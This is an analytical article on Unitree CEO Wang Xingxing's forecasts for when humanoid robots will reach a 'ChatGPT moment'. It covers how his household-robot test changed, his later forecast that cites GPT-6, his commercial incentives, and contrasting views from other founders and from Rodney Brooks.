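Some of Wang's forecasts can already be checked. Geopolitechs' *Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing on Robotics, Industrial Challenges, and Growth* (2025) records several from a conference in Tianjin in June 2025. He expected humanoids to play football better than people within 6 to 12 months, to be in factories in 2026, and possibly to enter households on a large scale that year. Factories did get robots, though mostly for trials. The household forecast was wrong. Wang listed Unitree's recent achievements in a July 2026 speech, reported by 任 (2026) in *王兴兴：具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”有望两三年内到来*. The list includes a running record and the gala, but not football.

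The forecast that robots will tidy rooms runs until mid-2027. On a generous reading, the Beijing cleaning service's helper robot already meets it, although that robot comes with a human cleaner. Ngo (2025) reports in *China's Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing* that Wang also said that same week in June that the "ChatGPT moment" still needed time. He therefore already considered a few useful chores to be less than the breakthrough.

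His forecast about running was much more accurate. In March 2026, he predicted that a humanoid would beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record around the middle of the year, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree founder says humanoid robots will run faster than Usain Bolt* (2026). Tiangong Ultra did so in August. It makes sense that he forecasts speed better, because engineers can measure it, plot its progress and see which motor is limiting it, but they have no comparable curve for how well a robot works in an unfamiliar kitchen.

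### From a bottle of water to 80 percent of tasks

The forecast slipped partly because the definition became more demanding. In August 2025, the test was a single errand in which the robot had to understand its owner, find the right person in a crowd and smoothly hand over a bottle. That is hard, but a company could train a robot for this errand until it passed, and the robot might still be unable to open a drawer.

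The later test closes this loophole by covering most of what people might ask for. The Shanghai government's *Global experts chart future of humanoid robotics at CIIE forum* (2025) adds the condition that the robot has had no prior training for the tasks, and keeps "fetch a glass of water" as an example request. By March 2026, Yicai's *China’s Robotics Firms Race Toward Industry ‘ChatGPT Moment’* was describing the test as completing 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar settings.

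The August 2026 version is stricter than the March test because it requires a success rate of about 80 percent in any unfamiliar place. A robot that completes 80 percent of tasks in four homes out of five, and none in the fifth, has an overall success rate of 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8). It passes the March test but fails the August version.

Even 64 percent would be a remarkable result for a robot in homes it had never seen. If a typical task takes ten steps and the robot can't retry any of them, it has to get each step right 97.8 percent of the time to complete 80 percent of tasks.

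But a robot could pass and still be a poor servant, because it would fail two requests out of ten, and the test doesn't distinguish between failing to find a cup and injuring a child by dropping it. The test also has no time limit, although Wang names efficiency as one of the two problems that keep robots out of large-scale use. He hasn't said who would choose the tasks, and a maker that chose its own could pass years earlier than one tested on tasks chosen by outsiders.

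### Why he shortened the forecast in October

Wang's reason for the change in October was GPT-6, OpenAI's latest general-purpose model. At the opening of an industry fair in Shanghai on 12 October, he said his biggest mistake of the past decade or so was "not believing in AI enough", according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026). He said Unitree had tried GPT-6 on its robots with very good results, and that GPT-7, due in 2027, might solve the remaining problems outright. Ten days later, he said that almost everyone, himself included, still had too little faith in AI, according to 界面's *宇树科技王兴兴：目前物理AI已经看到被击穿的苗头* (2026).

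Wang gave no success rates for the GPT-6 tests, so it is hard to say how much one can conclude from them. A better general model should help a robot understand a request, recognize what is in the room and plan the steps. It helps less with the last few millimetres, which he had called the main bottleneck seven weeks earlier. At the same fair, he said that data from real robots remained crucial for that part of the job, according to 胡 (2026), in *“GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？*.

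Better general models could also help indirectly, by speeding up the engineering. Unitree is working on a loop in which an AI agent searches research papers and open-source code, writes control software for a robot and tests it in simulation. A large model then runs the software on a real robot, AI and people score the result, and the agent uses the scores in its next attempt. According to 高, Wang argues that the loop will improve each time the underlying model does. If it works, progress could be much faster than past experience suggests. In October, though, Wang said this approach was still rather primitive in robotics, and that human engineers did the training and debugging.

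### His interest in the answer

Wang's company benefits when people expect useful robots soon. Unitree was already preparing to list its shares when he gave the one-to-five-year forecast in August 2025, and optimism helps sell shares. But his forecasts do not follow that incentive very closely. During the year before the listing, he moved his earliest date from 2026 to 2028, and the day after trading began, he added a slower case of five to ten years. Caution can also help the head of a listed company, because investors can hold an over-confident promise against him.

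The October forecast came during a slump in Unitree's share price and might have been meant to support the price, but the shares fell for three more days.

Wang also has a less obvious commercial interest in his forecast of who will make the breakthrough. Unitree's strength is in robot bodies and movement. If OpenAI or anyone else builds a model that makes robots useful, Unitree can sell the bodies without having developed the model itself.

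### What other people expect

Galbot's founder, Wang He, gave a single year, 2028, at the August conference. Wu and colleagues report that his test has two parts. A robot must succeed 70 to 80 percent of the time, without practice, at tasks people can do without special training. A person with no technical skills must also be able to train it further until it does a particular job reliably. The second part fills a gap in Wang Xingxing's test, since an employer needs a robot to succeed more than 80 percent of the time. The Next Web questions whether the two founders' nearly identical percentages reflect real agreement among engineers or an industry talking point. Both founders' companies sell robots, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

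Other speakers at the Shanghai fair were more guarded. Xiang Shaoqing, a co-founder of the robotics company Sharpa, said that the computers robots can carry are not yet powerful enough for the work, so for now much of the processing will have to happen in remote data centres. He said robots might reach ordinary households in ten years. Sharpa's plans don't depend on household use. The company has a robot making ice cream at a fixed station in a Shanghai shop and intends to place 30,000 in restaurants, shops and hotels. Each customer would collect a little data and briefly train the robot for its job.

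Wang Jian, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who directs the research institute Zhejiang Lab, said that the field was still at an early stage and that even the shape of the robots had not matured. He urged manufacturers to share the industrial data they keep to themselves, because he thinks AI and industry will be hard to combine without it. GPT-7 would not solve that problem by itself, because a model can't learn from data its makers don't have.

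The American roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is much more sceptical. At the start of 2026, he predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would still be pathetic compared with that of human hands after 2036, the last year in Wang's slowest case. Both men could be right, because carrying cups, loading a washing machine and putting toys in a box don't require a hand as good as a person's. A robot might reach 80 percent on chores like these and still be unable to thread a needle.
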